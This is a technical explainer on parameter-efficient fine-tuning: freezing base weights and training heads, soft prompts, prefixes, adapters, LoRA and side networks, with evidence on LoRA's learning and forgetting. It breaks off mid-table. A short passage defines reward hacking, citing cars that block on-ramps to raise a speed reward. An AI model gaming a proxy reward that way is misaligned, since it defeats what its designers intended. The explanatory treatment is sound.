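# Freezing a pretrained model and training only small added modules

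## What freezing a model means

Freezing a model means leaving the weights of a trained neural network unchanged while training something attached to it. The attached part is usually small, such as a few extra layers, a new output stage, or a pair of thin matrices. Developers freeze models so that they can adapt one large network to many tasks without retraining it each time, and some also hope to preserve what the network already does well. How well freezing preserves those abilities depends on what stays fixed, and "the model" can mean several different things.

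### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the results, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes a new list to the next layer. The multipliers are the network's *weights*. They are stored in a file and are the same for every input. The network's *parameters* include the weights and also the constants that a layer adds. The lists passed between layers are the *activations*, which exist only while the network runs and change with the input.

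Training changes the weights. PyTorch's *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017), a tutorial for a widely used software library for neural networks, walks through a single step. The network makes a prediction from an example, which is the forward pass. A *loss* function then turns the gap between the prediction and the right answer into one number, L. In the backward pass the software works back from the loss through the layers and computes a *gradient* for each weight w, written ∂L/∂w: the rate at which the loss would rise if w went up a little. Finally an optimiser moves each weight a small step the other way:

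w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The step size η is the learning rate. Training is this step over and over, on different examples.

Developers first train a large model on a huge, varied dataset, a stage called pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this involves billions or trillions of examples, takes weeks or months, and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The report calls the resulting model a base model. In work on added modules, the term is slightly broader and covers any large pretrained network that somebody adds something to, even if it has had further training since.

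Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data chosen for some purpose. In *full* fine-tuning, every weight may change. *Progtuning* (2025) describes a practical problem with this, which is that each task then needs its own complete copy of the model. A company with ten tasks ends up storing ten large networks.

### A fixed part and a trained part

The alternative splits the parameters in two. Write the combined model as

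f(x; W₀, m)

where x is the input, W₀ stands for the base weights as they were at the start, and m stands for the parameters of the added module. Training searches for the m that gives the lowest average loss and treats W₀ as a constant. Full fine-tuning has no m in this sense: it starts at W₀ and lets all of it move.

A module can go in different places. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, distinguish two arrangements, and their notation makes the difference easy to see. Call the base model φ_w(x), with weights w. In feature-based transfer a new function χ_v takes the base model's output and does something with it, so the whole thing is χ_v(φ_w(x)), and training touches only v. With adapters, the new parameters go *inside* the network, between its layers, which gives a new function ψ_{w,v}(x) that no longer splits neatly into "first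 the base, then the module". Houlsby and colleagues set the starting values v₀ so that ψ_{w,v₀}(x) ≈ φ_w(x). On the first training step, then, the combined model behaves almost exactly like the base model, and it moves away from there as v changes. (LoRA, which adds a trained low-rank change to existing weight matrices, is another member of this family.)

Feature-based transfer takes only a few lines of code. The PyTorch tutorial loads ResNet-18, a small pretrained image classifier, turns off the gradient flag on every parameter, and replaces the last layer with a new one that has 512 inputs and 10 outputs. Training updates only the new layer's 5,130 parameters, including 10 biases, and leaves the other roughly 11 million unchanged.

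Freezing the base model, training few parameters and confining the added module to one place are separate choices, though they often go together. Training one small layer of the base model itself changes few parameters, but the base is then not fully frozen. This still fits the definition of parameter-efficient fine-tuning in *Progtuning*, which requires only that *most* parameters stay frozen. A module attached to a completely frozen base can have a billion parameters, and even a very small module can have a part in every layer of the network.

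### Gradients pass through frozen layers

Gradients can still pass backwards through a frozen layer to reach a trainable module earlier in the network, and in some designs they have to.

Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, built such a design to give a text-only language model access to images. A language model first turns each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers. The added module is an image encoder that turns a picture into a couple of embeddings of the same length, which go into the language model ahead of the text as if they were words. The language model then predicts a caption. The software computes the loss from that caption, after the last frozen layer, but the parameters it has to adjust are in the image encoder, before the first frozen layer. To adjust them, it has to calculate how the loss would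 change if the image embeddings changed, which depends on all the frozen layers in between.

The chain rule of calculus handles this. If the module outputs h and the frozen layers turn h into y, then

∂L/∂m = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂h · ∂h/∂m

The middle factor comes from the base weights. The calculation reads them and writes nothing back.

As a toy example, suppose the base model is a single frozen weight, w = 3, and a module with a single trainable parameter, m = 1, sits in front of it. The input x is 2 and the right answer is 12. The module outputs h = m·x = 2, the frozen layer outputs y = w·h = 6, and the squared-error loss is (6 − 12)² = 36. The gradient of the loss is −12 with respect to y, −12 × 3 = −36 with respect to h, and −36 × 2 = −72 with respect to m. With a learning rate of 0.01, one update raises m to 1.72. Now h is 3.44, the output is 10.32, and the loss is about 2.8. The weight w is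 still 3, although it was used to compute both the output and the gradient for m.

Freezing doesn't save as much computation as one might expect. According to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, the software records an operation for the backward pass only if at least one of its inputs needs a gradient. If the added module is at the end of the model, nothing before it needs a gradient, so the backward pass can stop early. If the module is at the front, the backward pass has to go all the way back through the base model, and the only saving is skipping the gradients for the base weights.

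Blocking the flow of gradients takes a different operation, the *stop-gradient*, which passes values forward unchanged but passes no gradient back. PyTorch's "no-grad" mode has this effect on whatever runs inside it. If the frozen language model ran in that mode, the image encoder would get no gradient from the captions and would learn nothing from them. So freezing a layer prevents updates to its own weights, while a stop-gradient prevents updates to all weights upstream of it, unless the gradient can reach them by another path.

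### What "protecting the model" can refer to

Freezing guarantees only that the stored weight doesn't change. In the toy case, the weight stayed at 3 during training, but the activation going into the frozen layer rose from 2 to 3.44 and the output rose from 6 to 10.32. Somebody who claims that freezing "protected the model" could mean the weight, the activation or the output.

Freezing keeps the stored base weights unchanged, which anyone can check by comparing the files before and after training. Detaching the module gives back the original model. This holds only while the module stays separate, since merging writes its change into the base weights. Other stored numbers in a frozen network can still change. Batch normalisation, a common kind of layer in image networks, keeps running averages of the data that passes through it and updates them during the forward pass without any gradient.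 Turning off the gradient flag doesn't stop these updates. The layer has to be in evaluation mode, which PyTorch controls with a separate switch.

Whether the frozen model's activations change depends on where the added module sits. If the module comes after the base model's last layer, the base model's activations for a given input stay the same. If it sits between layers, the activations in all later layers can change. Houlsby and colleagues describe adapters as changing the distribution of activations throughout the network, and adapters work by making this change. A module in front of the first layer can change every activation in the base model and give the frozen layers inputs unlike any they received in pretraining.

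Freezing the base weights does not guarantee anything about how the combined model behaves, since people train modules in order to change behaviour. If an output module learns to give the same answer to every question, the system is useless even though the base weights are intact. The same limit applies to the remark by Houlsby and colleagues that an adapter-based model has "perfect memory of previous tasks". They keep one set of adapters per task and leave the shared weights alone, so the model performs an old task as before when that task's adapters are attached. This does not guarantee how it performs the old task with the *new* task's adapters attached.

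Two questions still need evidence. The first is what freezing the weights protects in practice, besides the weight file itself. The second is when the model still gets worse, either because someone trained the base weights or because an added module degraded the combined model while the base weights stayed unchanged.

### Ways of getting worse

"Worse" covers several different failures.

*Forgetting* is the loss of ability on earlier tasks after training on a new one. For example, a model that translates French well may translate it badly after training only on legal contracts. In full fine-tuning, this happens because training on the new task overwrites weights that the old task relied on. Freezing the base model keeps those weights unchanged, but the combined model can still lose the old ability while the added module is active.

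Data are *out-of-distribution* when they differ systematically from the data used in training. Models are usually tested on examples held out at random from the same collection as the training data, so the two sets don't differ in this way. An X-ray classifier trained on scans from three hospitals is working out-of-distribution when it gets scans from a fourth. Whether an input is out-of-distribution also depends on which training data is meant. A module's own training set may be tiny next to the pretraining data, so an input can be entirely new to the module but ordinary for the base model.

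*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from elsewhere. Its best-known example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass they stand on and misses a cow on a beach. More loosely, a shortcut is any way to lower the loss or raise a reward without learning what the designers intended. The training data may not rule out a shortcut. If every cow in the collection stands on grass, a classifier that detects grass can get the same loss as one that detects cows.

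*Reward hacking* is the version of this that belongs to reinforcement learning, where training raises a numerical reward in place of matching given answers. The reward is nearly always a stand-in for something harder to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the term for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance by the true one. That leaves open how poor is poor. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets the bar by comparison with a starting point, the *base policy* (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). If R is the true reward and J(π, R) is how much of it a policy π collects, then a policy π trained on the proxy is reward hacking when

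J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

In the paper's example, a traffic controller is rewarded for average speed, and its self-driving cars block the on-ramps so that motorway traffic flows freely. The cars on the ramps go nowhere, and the result is worse than ordinary human driving. This test is stricter than the everyday use of the term, which also covers cases where the score rises but the real quality doesn't improve. It suits pretrained models well, because the model before reward training is an obvious choice of base policy.

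The last term is a measurement. The *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler) gives the distance that one probability distribution has moved from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

Suppose the base model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each as the next word, and the combined model gives them 90% and 10%. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the combined model from the base is about 0.37. It would be zero if the two agreed exactly. Swapping the two models gives about 0.51, so the divergence isn't a distance in the strict sense, and it matters which direction is reported.

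KL divergence between a base model and a combined model measures a change in behaviour, not in the stored weights, so it can be large even when the base weights are identical. A small divergence shows only that behaviour changed little on the inputs measured. A module may barely affect the model's answers to everyday questions but completely change its answers to a kind of question that was not in the sample.

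## How the added modules work

Most added modules today attach to a *transformer*, the type of network behind nearly all large language models and many image models. A transformer cuts its input into *tokens* (words, pieces of words or patches of an image), turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of similar layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. In the attention part, each token gets a *query* vector, a *key* vector and a *value* vector. Each token's new vector mixes in the values of other tokens, with more weight on those whose keys better match its query. The feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts mostly multiply vectors by large weight matrices, four in the attention part and two in the feed-forward part.

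A module can go after this stack, before it, inside it or alongside it. Its position settles much of what it can do.

### Output heads and probes

An *output head* goes at the end. It takes the base model's last activations, a vector h of d numbers, and computes one score per possible answer:

scores = V·h + c

Training adjusts the matrix V and the constants c. With C possible answers, there are C·d weights and C constants, which gives the 5,130 parameters in the ResNet-18 example. A head receives only h, so it cannot recover details of the input that the earlier layers have dropped.

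A *probe* often uses the same formula for a different purpose. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced it as a tool for studying networks. A researcher attaches a small linear classifier to an intermediate layer to see how well a simple rule can extract the right answer from that layer's activations. In the paper's experiments, extracting the answer got steadily easier from one layer to the next. The probe's output never goes back into the network, so the probe doesn't change the base model's answers.

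### Modules that change only the input

A module can also change only the model's input and leave every layer as it is. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) trained a single pattern of pixel changes and added it to every image given to an unchanged classifier. This made six image classifiers do a counting task and recognise handwritten digits, tasks they hadn't been trained for. They presented it as an attack, since someone who supplies the inputs can control what another person's model does. The frozen weights still matter a great deal. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) notes that earlier experiments got significantly worse results on networks with random weights than on trained ones.

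The image encoder used by Tsimpoukelli and colleagues also acts on a frozen language model through the model's input. A *noise hypernetwork* does the same with an image generator, adjusting only the random noise that the generator starts from.

For language models, the usual input module is a *soft prompt*. An ordinary prompt is text, so each of its embeddings has to be that of a real token. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, dropped this requirement. If the user's text becomes a table X of embeddings, one row per token, the base model receives

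[P; X]

where P is a table of p extra rows. Training can set the numbers in P to anything at all, and it changes nothing else. The cost is p times the embedding width. For a prompt of five rows on an 11-billion-parameter model, Lester and colleagues count 20,480 parameters, or 4,096 per row. They got the best results by starting the rows at the embeddings of the task's answer labels. After training, the nearest real words were usually still those labels, but beyond that they couldn't interpret what the prompts had become.

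### Prefixes

A *prefix* extends this idea to every layer. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, also put extra positions ahead of the text, but they trained the activations at those positions directly, layer by layer. With h_i for all the activations at position i, z_i for the token there and P for the trained table, their rule is

h_i = P[i] if i is in the prefix

h_i = LM(z_i, h_<i) otherwise

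In the second line, the frozen language model computes each position as usual, from its token and everything to the left. Since the prefix is always to the left, each layer's attention can draw on trained keys and values. Li and Liang point out that this can express more than changing the embeddings alone. They trained a prefix of about 250,000 parameters, roughly 0.1% of the model, to describe data tables in words.

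"Prefix-Tuning: Optimizing Continuous Prompts for Generation" reports the number of parameters stored, which can be quite different from the number trained. Updating the prefix matrix P directly made training unstable, so the paper generates P from a smaller matrix through an extra feed-forward network. The smaller matrix and the network are trained together, and only P is kept afterward.

A prefix also changes the model's behaviour before any training. The attention weights for a token add up to one, so a new position takes its share from the others. If a token attends equally to three positions, each gets a third. Add one prefix position with the same score and each gets a quarter, whatever value the new position holds. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, make the general point that prefix tuning doesn't start at the pretrained model.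 (They wrote this technical report with an AI model and did not submit it to a journal or conference.)

### Bottleneck adapters

Houlsby and colleagues put their modules inside the layers, one after the attention part and one after the feed-forward part. Each module takes the vector h coming out of that part and replaces it with

h′ = h + W_up · σ(W_down · h + b_down) + b_up

From right to left, the down-projection W_down reduces the d numbers in h to a much smaller set of m numbers, the bottleneck. The nonlinear function σ transforms these m numbers, the up-projection W_up expands them to d numbers again, and the *residual sum* adds the result to the original h. Training changes both matrices and both sets of constants, which contain 2md + d + m parameters in all. With d = 4,096 and m = 8, that is 69,640 parameters.

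Because of the residual sum, the module does nothing when its output is zero. Houlsby and colleagues therefore start the projections near zero, and they found that training may fail if the module's initial output is too far from zero. *AdapterTune* (Khazem, 2026) sets W_up and b_up to exactly zero, so the combined model starts out identical to the base model. In one of its tests on a small image classifier, this made results vary less between runs, though a small random start gave slightly higher accuracy on average. An exact match at the start therefore seems convenient but not necessary for training.

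### LoRA

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, also used two thin matrices, but attached them to a weight matrix instead of placing them after a whole part of a layer. Suppose a frozen layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA changes the output to

h = W₀x + (α/r) · B·A·x

where A has r rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and r is the rank. A squeezes x into r numbers, B expands these into d numbers, and the layer adds the result to its usual output. Training changes only A and B.

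A matrix in a large language model might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. A rank-8 LoRA for this matrix has 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 parameters in A and the same number in B, for a total of 65,536, or 0.39% of the number in the matrix. Using so few parameters limits the change LoRA can make. Although B·A is a full-sized matrix, everything it adds to the output is a mixture of the eight columns of B, so the change can go in only eight independent directions out of 4,096.

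The factor α/r scales the change the added module makes. Dividing by r keeps the change at roughly the same strength when a developer tries another rank. Hu and colleagues set α to the first r they tried and kept it there, while *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that later experiments favour α = 2r.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product B·A is then zero, and the combined model starts out as the base model. Setting both to zero would achieve that too, but then nothing would ever change. If G is the gradient of the loss for the whole matrix W₀ + (α/r)BA, the chain rule gives

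gradient for B = (α/r) · G · Aᵀ

gradient for A = (α/r) · Bᵀ · G

The raised T means that rows and columns swap places. Each gradient contains the other matrix as a factor, so if both matrices are zero, both gradients are zero and stay zero.

The earlier toy model shows what happens when b starts at zero and a does not. The frozen weight is 3, the input is 2 and the right answer is 12. A LoRA is added to the weight with α/r = 1, a = 0.5 and b = 0. The output is (3 + 0) × 2 = 6, as before, and G is −24. The gradient for b is −24 × 0.5 = −12, and the gradient for a is −24 × 0 = 0. A step with learning rate 0.01 raises b to 0.12 and leaves a at 0.5. Because b is no longer zero, the next step changes a as well.

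The starting values of A and B can be swapped. According to Li, Yang and colleagues, Hugging Face's widely used software starts A at zero when LoRA is applied to an embedding layer.

LoRA works on any weight matrix. Hu and colleagues applied it only to attention matrices, but developers now choose the matrices case by case. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) describes LoRA as the standard method for adapting large models efficiently. It includes a short program that adds LoRA to a model with about 3.09 billion parameters and trains 3,686,400, or 0.12% of the total. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also describes LoRA as standard, and lists bottleneck adapters as rarely used and prompts and prefixes as niche. LoRA has dozens of variants. In more than 3,000 experiments on 20 of them, He and colleagues found that plain LoRA, with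 a well-chosen learning rate, matched or beat most.

### Side networks

Prompts, prefixes, adapters and LoRA all feed into frozen layers, so training must send gradients back through them. A *side network* avoids this by running alongside the base model and taking copies of its activations as input.

In the original version, called Side-Tuning, the frozen base model and a side network get the same input, and the system adds their outputs. According to *Low-rank Attention Side-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024), the side network starts as a copy of the base model or, if their designs differ, as a network trained to imitate it. Only the side network trains after that.

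Sung, Cho and Bansal (2022), in *LST*, connected the two networks at every level, like the rungs of a ladder. Their side network is a narrow transformer, typically an eighth as wide as the base model. For each of its layers, the system shrinks the base model's activations at that level to the narrower width and mixes them with the output of the side layer below:

input to side layer i = μ_i · (base activations at level i) + (1 − μ_i) · (output of side layer i − 1)

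The trained gate μ_i lies between 0 and 1 and starts at one half. At the top, the system widens the side network's output back to the base model's width and passes it through the base model's frozen output layer to get a prediction. The side network feeds nothing into the base model's other layers, so their activations don't change.

Backpropagation uses values from the forward pass, so the software has to keep them in memory until the backward pass. Sung and colleagues divide these values into two sets of about equal size, one for computing the gradients of a layer's own weights and one for passing gradients to the layer below. Freezing the base model removes the need for the first set but not the second, so on their analysis adapters and LoRA can save at most half of this memory. A side network removes the need for both sets in the base model. In their tests it cut training memory by 69%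 compared with full fine-tuning, while other methods with a similar number of trained parameters cut it by 26%. An *action expert*, the module that produces a robot's movements from a vision-language model's activations, can have a layout similar to a side network's.

### Switching a module off

Removing a module that has not been merged into the base weights restores the base model exactly. This means leaving out the extra positions for a soft prompt or prefix, or skipping the B·A·x term for LoRA. The outputs are the same as before because the model does the same arithmetic on the same numbers.

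This assumes that the frozen weights are the original ones, but in some popular designs they are not. *QLoRA* saves memory by rounding the base weights to a coarser set of values and freezing the rounded copy. As Li, Yang and colleagues point out, the combined model then starts from the rounded weights, so detaching the LoRA gives back the rounded model. *PiSSA* starts with both A and B non-zero and subtracts their starting product from the frozen matrix, so the total initially equals the original matrix. If the original weight is 3 and the starting product is 1, removing the module leaves a frozen weight of 2. Removing it could severely damage the model, since PiSSA puts the dominant part of each matrix into the module. To recover the original, the developer has to add the starting product back to the frozen matrix.

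The first adapters have a milder version of this problem. Besides the bottleneck modules, Houlsby and colleagues trained a new output head and new values for *layer normalisation*, a step that rescales activations inside each layer. Recovering the original model therefore requires restoring the old normalisation values as well as removing the bottlenecks.

Keeping modules separate from the base model saves a lot of storage. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues report that a small LoRA takes up 35 megabytes and the model 350 gigabytes. One copy of the model and a hundred LoRAs therefore take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. The base model still has to be in memory whenever an adapted version runs.

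Training memory also falls, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes in the same example. He et al. attribute LoRA's saving mainly to the optimiser, which keeps extra running averages for each parameter it trains but none for frozen weights. The effect on training speed is less clear. Hu et al. measured 43.1 tokens per second per processor with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning, and they attribute the difference to not computing gradients for the frozen weights. He et al. stress that A and B add calculations, which they find most noticeable on a single processor. With many processors, training is faster overall because they have less data to send to each other.

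A separate module usually slows the finished model down a little, depending on the design. An adapter has few parameters, but the model can't begin its next step until the adapter has finished. Hu and colleagues timed GPT-2 medium, a small language model, with two kinds of adapter of 11 million parameters each. The adapters added 5% and 8% to the running time when the model processed 16 texts at a time, and 21% and 30% when it processed one short text at a time, as in a live chat. A side network requires running two networks, though Sung and colleagues note that matching levels can run at the same time. Soft prompts and prefixes take up room in the input, and *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) describes slower inference as the trade-off for their very small size.

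LoRA can avoid the slowdown. Because there is no nonlinear function between A and B, a developer can compute W₀ + (α/r)BA once and store the result, and the merged model runs as fast as the original. An adapter can't be merged this way because it has a nonlinear function, σ, in the middle. Merging makes LoRA harder to switch off, though, and makes it awkward to serve different tasks together. With separate modules, one frozen model can process a batch in which each text has its own prompt or its own LoRA.

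### Three properties that come apart

The table compares the designs by whether the base weights stay fixed, how many parameters they train, and where the module can act. For contrast, it includes *BitFit*, which trains only the constants that the base model's layers add.

| Design | All base weights fixed? | Trained parameters | What it can change inside the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output head | Yes | Few | Nothing |
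| Probe | Yes | Few | Nothing |
| Soft prompt | Yes | Very few | What enters the first layer |
| Prefix | Yes | Few | The keys and values available to attention in every layer |
| Bottleneck adapter | Yes, apart from any retrained normalisation | Few | The vectors passed from one part to the next |
| LoRA | Yes, until merged | Few | The calculation in every layer that has one |
| Side network | Yes | Few, or as many as the base model | Nothing |
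| BitFit | No | Few | The added constants in every layer |

*Adapters* (2023), a paper about a software library for these methods, uses "adapter" for the whole family, whether the trained parameters are new or a chosen part of the pretrained ones. BitFit trains the pretrained model's bias terms, so undoing the training requires a copy of their original values. Side-Tuning leaves every base weight fixed, but its side network is sometimes as large as the base model.

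LoRA keeps the base weights fixed and trains few parameters, but it can act throughout the network. A module that changes only the input is limited in a way that LoRA is not. If the base model computes f(x) and the module turns x into g(x), the combined model computes f(g(x)), so it can only produce outputs that the base model would already have produced for some input.

For example, if a frozen layer takes two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and outputs (h₁ + h₂, h₁ + h₂), no module in front of it can make the two outputs differ, however many parameters the module has. A rank-1 LoRA on the layer can make them differ with four parameters. If B is a column with entries 1 and 0, A is a row with entries 1 and 0, and α/r = 1, the outputs become (2h₁ + h₂, h₁ + h₂).

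Lester and colleagues ran into a similar limit with real models. Their base model, T5, had learned in pretraining to fill gaps in text, and every answer it gave began with a special marker. They expected this behavior to be easy to undo with full fine-tuning but hard to undo with a soft prompt. On many tasks, the mid-sized models with soft prompts never learned to give a valid answer and scored zero. They fixed this by training the base model for up to 100,000 more steps on ordinary text before freezing it. The largest model did well even without the extra training, so the limit may matter less in practice for a large base model.

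The limit is also looser than it sounds, because the rows of a soft prompt don't have to match any word. The module can therefore use input vectors that no typed text could produce. The base model's weights still determine how it responds to these vectors, but nobody may ever have seen those responses.

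## What a small module learns and what the combined model forgets

If an added module learns nothing, the combined model behaves as the base model did, so it forgets nothing. A claim that a method "forgets less" therefore means little unless we know how much the model learned. The fairest way to compare two methods is to train a model with each to the same score on the new task, then measure how much each model has lost on the old ones. Only some studies do this. Most of the evidence is about LoRA, usually compared with full fine-tuning.

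### How much LoRA can learn

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compared the two methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 language models. The researchers varied the rank from 1 to 512 and tried a range of learning rates in every setting, so that neither method lost because of a badly chosen rate. For supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, they used one dataset of general instructions and one of worked reasoning. They measured log loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the correct next token.

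With a high rank, LoRA's loss fell at almost the same rate as that of full fine-tuning. With a low rank, it followed the same curve for a while and then fell more slowly, and this slowdown came sooner at lower ranks. The researchers attribute this to the module running out of capacity. After that point, its loss keeps falling, but each further example lowers it less.

A rough calculation suggests how large a dataset a LoRA can memorise. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work in which neural networks could store about 2 bits per parameter. Language models usually have a loss of around 1 bit per token, so memorising a dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. A rank-256 LoRA on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B has 0.70 billion parameters, so it could store about 1.4 billion bits, enough for a dataset of roughly 1.4 billion tokens. Instruction datasets are usually much smaller than this, and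 pretraining datasets are much larger. The calculation overstates the capacity needed, since a model can learn from data without memorising it, and the lab says it can't yet predict exactly when LoRA will fall behind full fine-tuning.

Where LoRA is applied also matters, regardless of its size. Many later papers followed Hu and colleagues in applying it only to attention matrices. In the new experiments, a rank-256 LoRA on the attention matrices of Llama-3.1-8B learned less than a rank-128 LoRA on the feed-forward matrices, although the two have almost the same number of parameters (0.25 and 0.24 billion). Applying LoRA to both sets of matrices worked no better than applying it to the feed-forward ones alone. This may be because the feed-forward layers have the most parameters in a transformer, and early in fine-tuning the layers with the most parameters have the most influence on how training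 on one example changes the model's output on another. A LoRA that leaves them out would therefore learn differently from full fine-tuning from the start.

LoRA's best learning rate was also about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and a fit across 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a factor of 9.8. For runs under about 100 steps, preliminary evidence suggested a factor of around 15. A higher factor for short runs makes some sense, because B starts at zero and learning speeds up as it grows. But nobody at Thinking Machines Lab can explain why the factor is ten. Their derivation predicts a factor equal to the model's width divided by 2α, which is 64 for a width of 4,096 and their α of 32. Anyone who switches from full fine-tuning to LoRA and keeps the old learning rate will probably make LoRA look worse than it is.

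On a set of 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA's performance suffered more than full fine-tuning's at every rank when each training step averaged over a large batch of examples. This is probably because a product of two matrices is harder to train than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so the difference may not matter much.

### Why reinforcement learning needs so little capacity

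The most surprising result came from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. On two sets of maths problems, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, even at rank 1. In a larger run with Qwen3-8B and harder problems, LoRAs of different ranks and full fine-tuning improved almost identically, including on competition problems outside the training set. With both methods, the models learned to write longer reasoning, checking their work and going back to fix mistakes.

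Thinking Machines Lab had expected this because of an argument about information. In the simplest form of this training, called policy gradient, the update from one attempt is

G = S · Adv

S is the gradient of the attempt's log-probability, which points in the direction that would make this attempt more likely. It depends only on the model and the attempt. Adv, the advantage, is a single number for how much better the reward was than the average for other attempts at the same problem. All of the update's information about which answers earn a reward therefore comes from Adv. If Adv can take K values, it carries at most log₂ K bits, so a right-or-wrong reward gives about one bit per attempt. In supervised training, every token of the given answer carries information, so when answers run to thousands of tokens, supervised training provides around a thousand times as much information per token.

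The maths run used about 320,000 attempts, 32 for each of about 10,000 problems, so the module had at most about 320,000 bits to learn. A rank-1 LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, almost ten times the number of bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, trained on 5.3 million attempts. The researchers predict that a low-rank LoRA could reproduce its results.

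The argument shows that a rank-1 module can hold the information, but not that a rank-1 change can produce the right behaviour. Only experiments can show that, and so far they do so mainly for maths problems with checkable answers. The one-bit figure applies to policy gradients with a single reward at the end of each attempt. An algorithm that trains the model to predict what it will observe could extract more from each attempt. The figure is also an upper limit. If no attempt succeeds, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

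### Replications and a case where LoRA scored lower

Others have reproduced the main findings on different models. Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret* describes training the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 on maths problems for 500 reinforcement-learning steps. A rank-1 LoRA with ten times the learning rate matched the reward curve of full fine-tuning. The curve measures reward on the training problems, not performance on new ones. mlsquare's public code repository *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* reports that LoRA also matched full fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B when there was little training data, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. LoRA's best learning rate was again about ten times that of full fine-tuning.

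A more recent study had the opposite result. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions, with other language models rating each answer against a list of criteria. They tried three versions of the reward, with different judges and ways of combining the ratings. On 1,000 test questions, full fine-tuning scored 0.296, 0.317 and 0.330 with the three rewards, while a rank-32 LoRA on all attention and feed-forward matrices scored 0.295 with each. The model scored 0.266 before this training, so LoRA improved it, but the better rewards didn't improve it further.

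A low learning rate seems a likelier explanation for the LoRA's results than the lack of capacity that Liu and colleagues suggest. By the information argument, the LoRA should have had enough capacity. Each run had 100 steps and 6,400 attempts, and even a ten-point rating carries at most 3.3 bits, so a run supplied at most about 21,000 bits. A rank-32 LoRA on a model this size has tens of millions of parameters. The training settings list a single learning rate, 0.000005, for all runs. If the LoRA runs used it too, they trained at perhaps a tenth of the rate they needed, or less given how short the runs were. The LoRA run with the first reward did learn more slowly than the others. These results are therefore good evidence that LoRA can reduce accuracy under settings people really use, but weak evidence that it has to.

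With the first reward, LoRA and full fine-tuning scored practically the same, so their other effects can be compared fairly. LoRA kept the length of answers much closer to the base model's. The base model's answers averaged 1,610 characters, compared with 1,629 after LoRA training and 3,869 after full fine-tuning.

### What the combined model forgets

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) measured both learning and forgetting, while the Thinking Machines Lab results don't cover forgetting. Its base model, Llama-2-7B, is old, but the paper includes enough numbers to compare the methods at matching points.

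They trained it on either programming or maths, using either instruction tuning or continued pretraining. Instruction tuning used about 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, or 103 million tokens of maths ones, with up to 16 passes through the data. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. For programming, the new-task score was the share of attempts at 164 short problems in which the model's program passed all the tests. For maths, it was the share of school word problems the model solved. To measure forgetting, they averaged accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, where guessing would score about 0.33. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRAs of rank 16, 64 and 256.

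The paper's main text reports retention scores after 16 passes over programming instructions, which were 0.509 with a rank-64 LoRA and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. This comparison matches the amount of training but not the skill gained. The rank-64 LoRA also learned less programming, scoring 0.417 on the programming problems after four passes, against 0.470 for full fine-tuning. The retention scores alone therefore can't show that LoRA offers a better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

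A fairer comparison takes the rank-256 LoRA and looks for points where the two methods agree on either the new-task score or the retained score:

| Training data | Rank-256 LoRA: new task / retained | Full fine-tuning: new task / retained | What roughly matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, instruction tuning | 0.498 / 0.631 (4 passes) | 0.497 / 0.446 (8 passes) | New-task score |
| Programming, continued pretraining | 0.224 / 0.617 (20 billion tokens) | 0.218 / 0.599 (4 billion tokens) | New-task score |
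| Maths, instruction tuning | 0.625 / 0.599 (4 passes) | 0.641 / 0.599 (2 passes) | Retained score |
| Maths, continued pretraining | 0.203 / 0.620 (16 billion tokens) | 0.293 / 0.618 (20 billion tokens) | Retained score |

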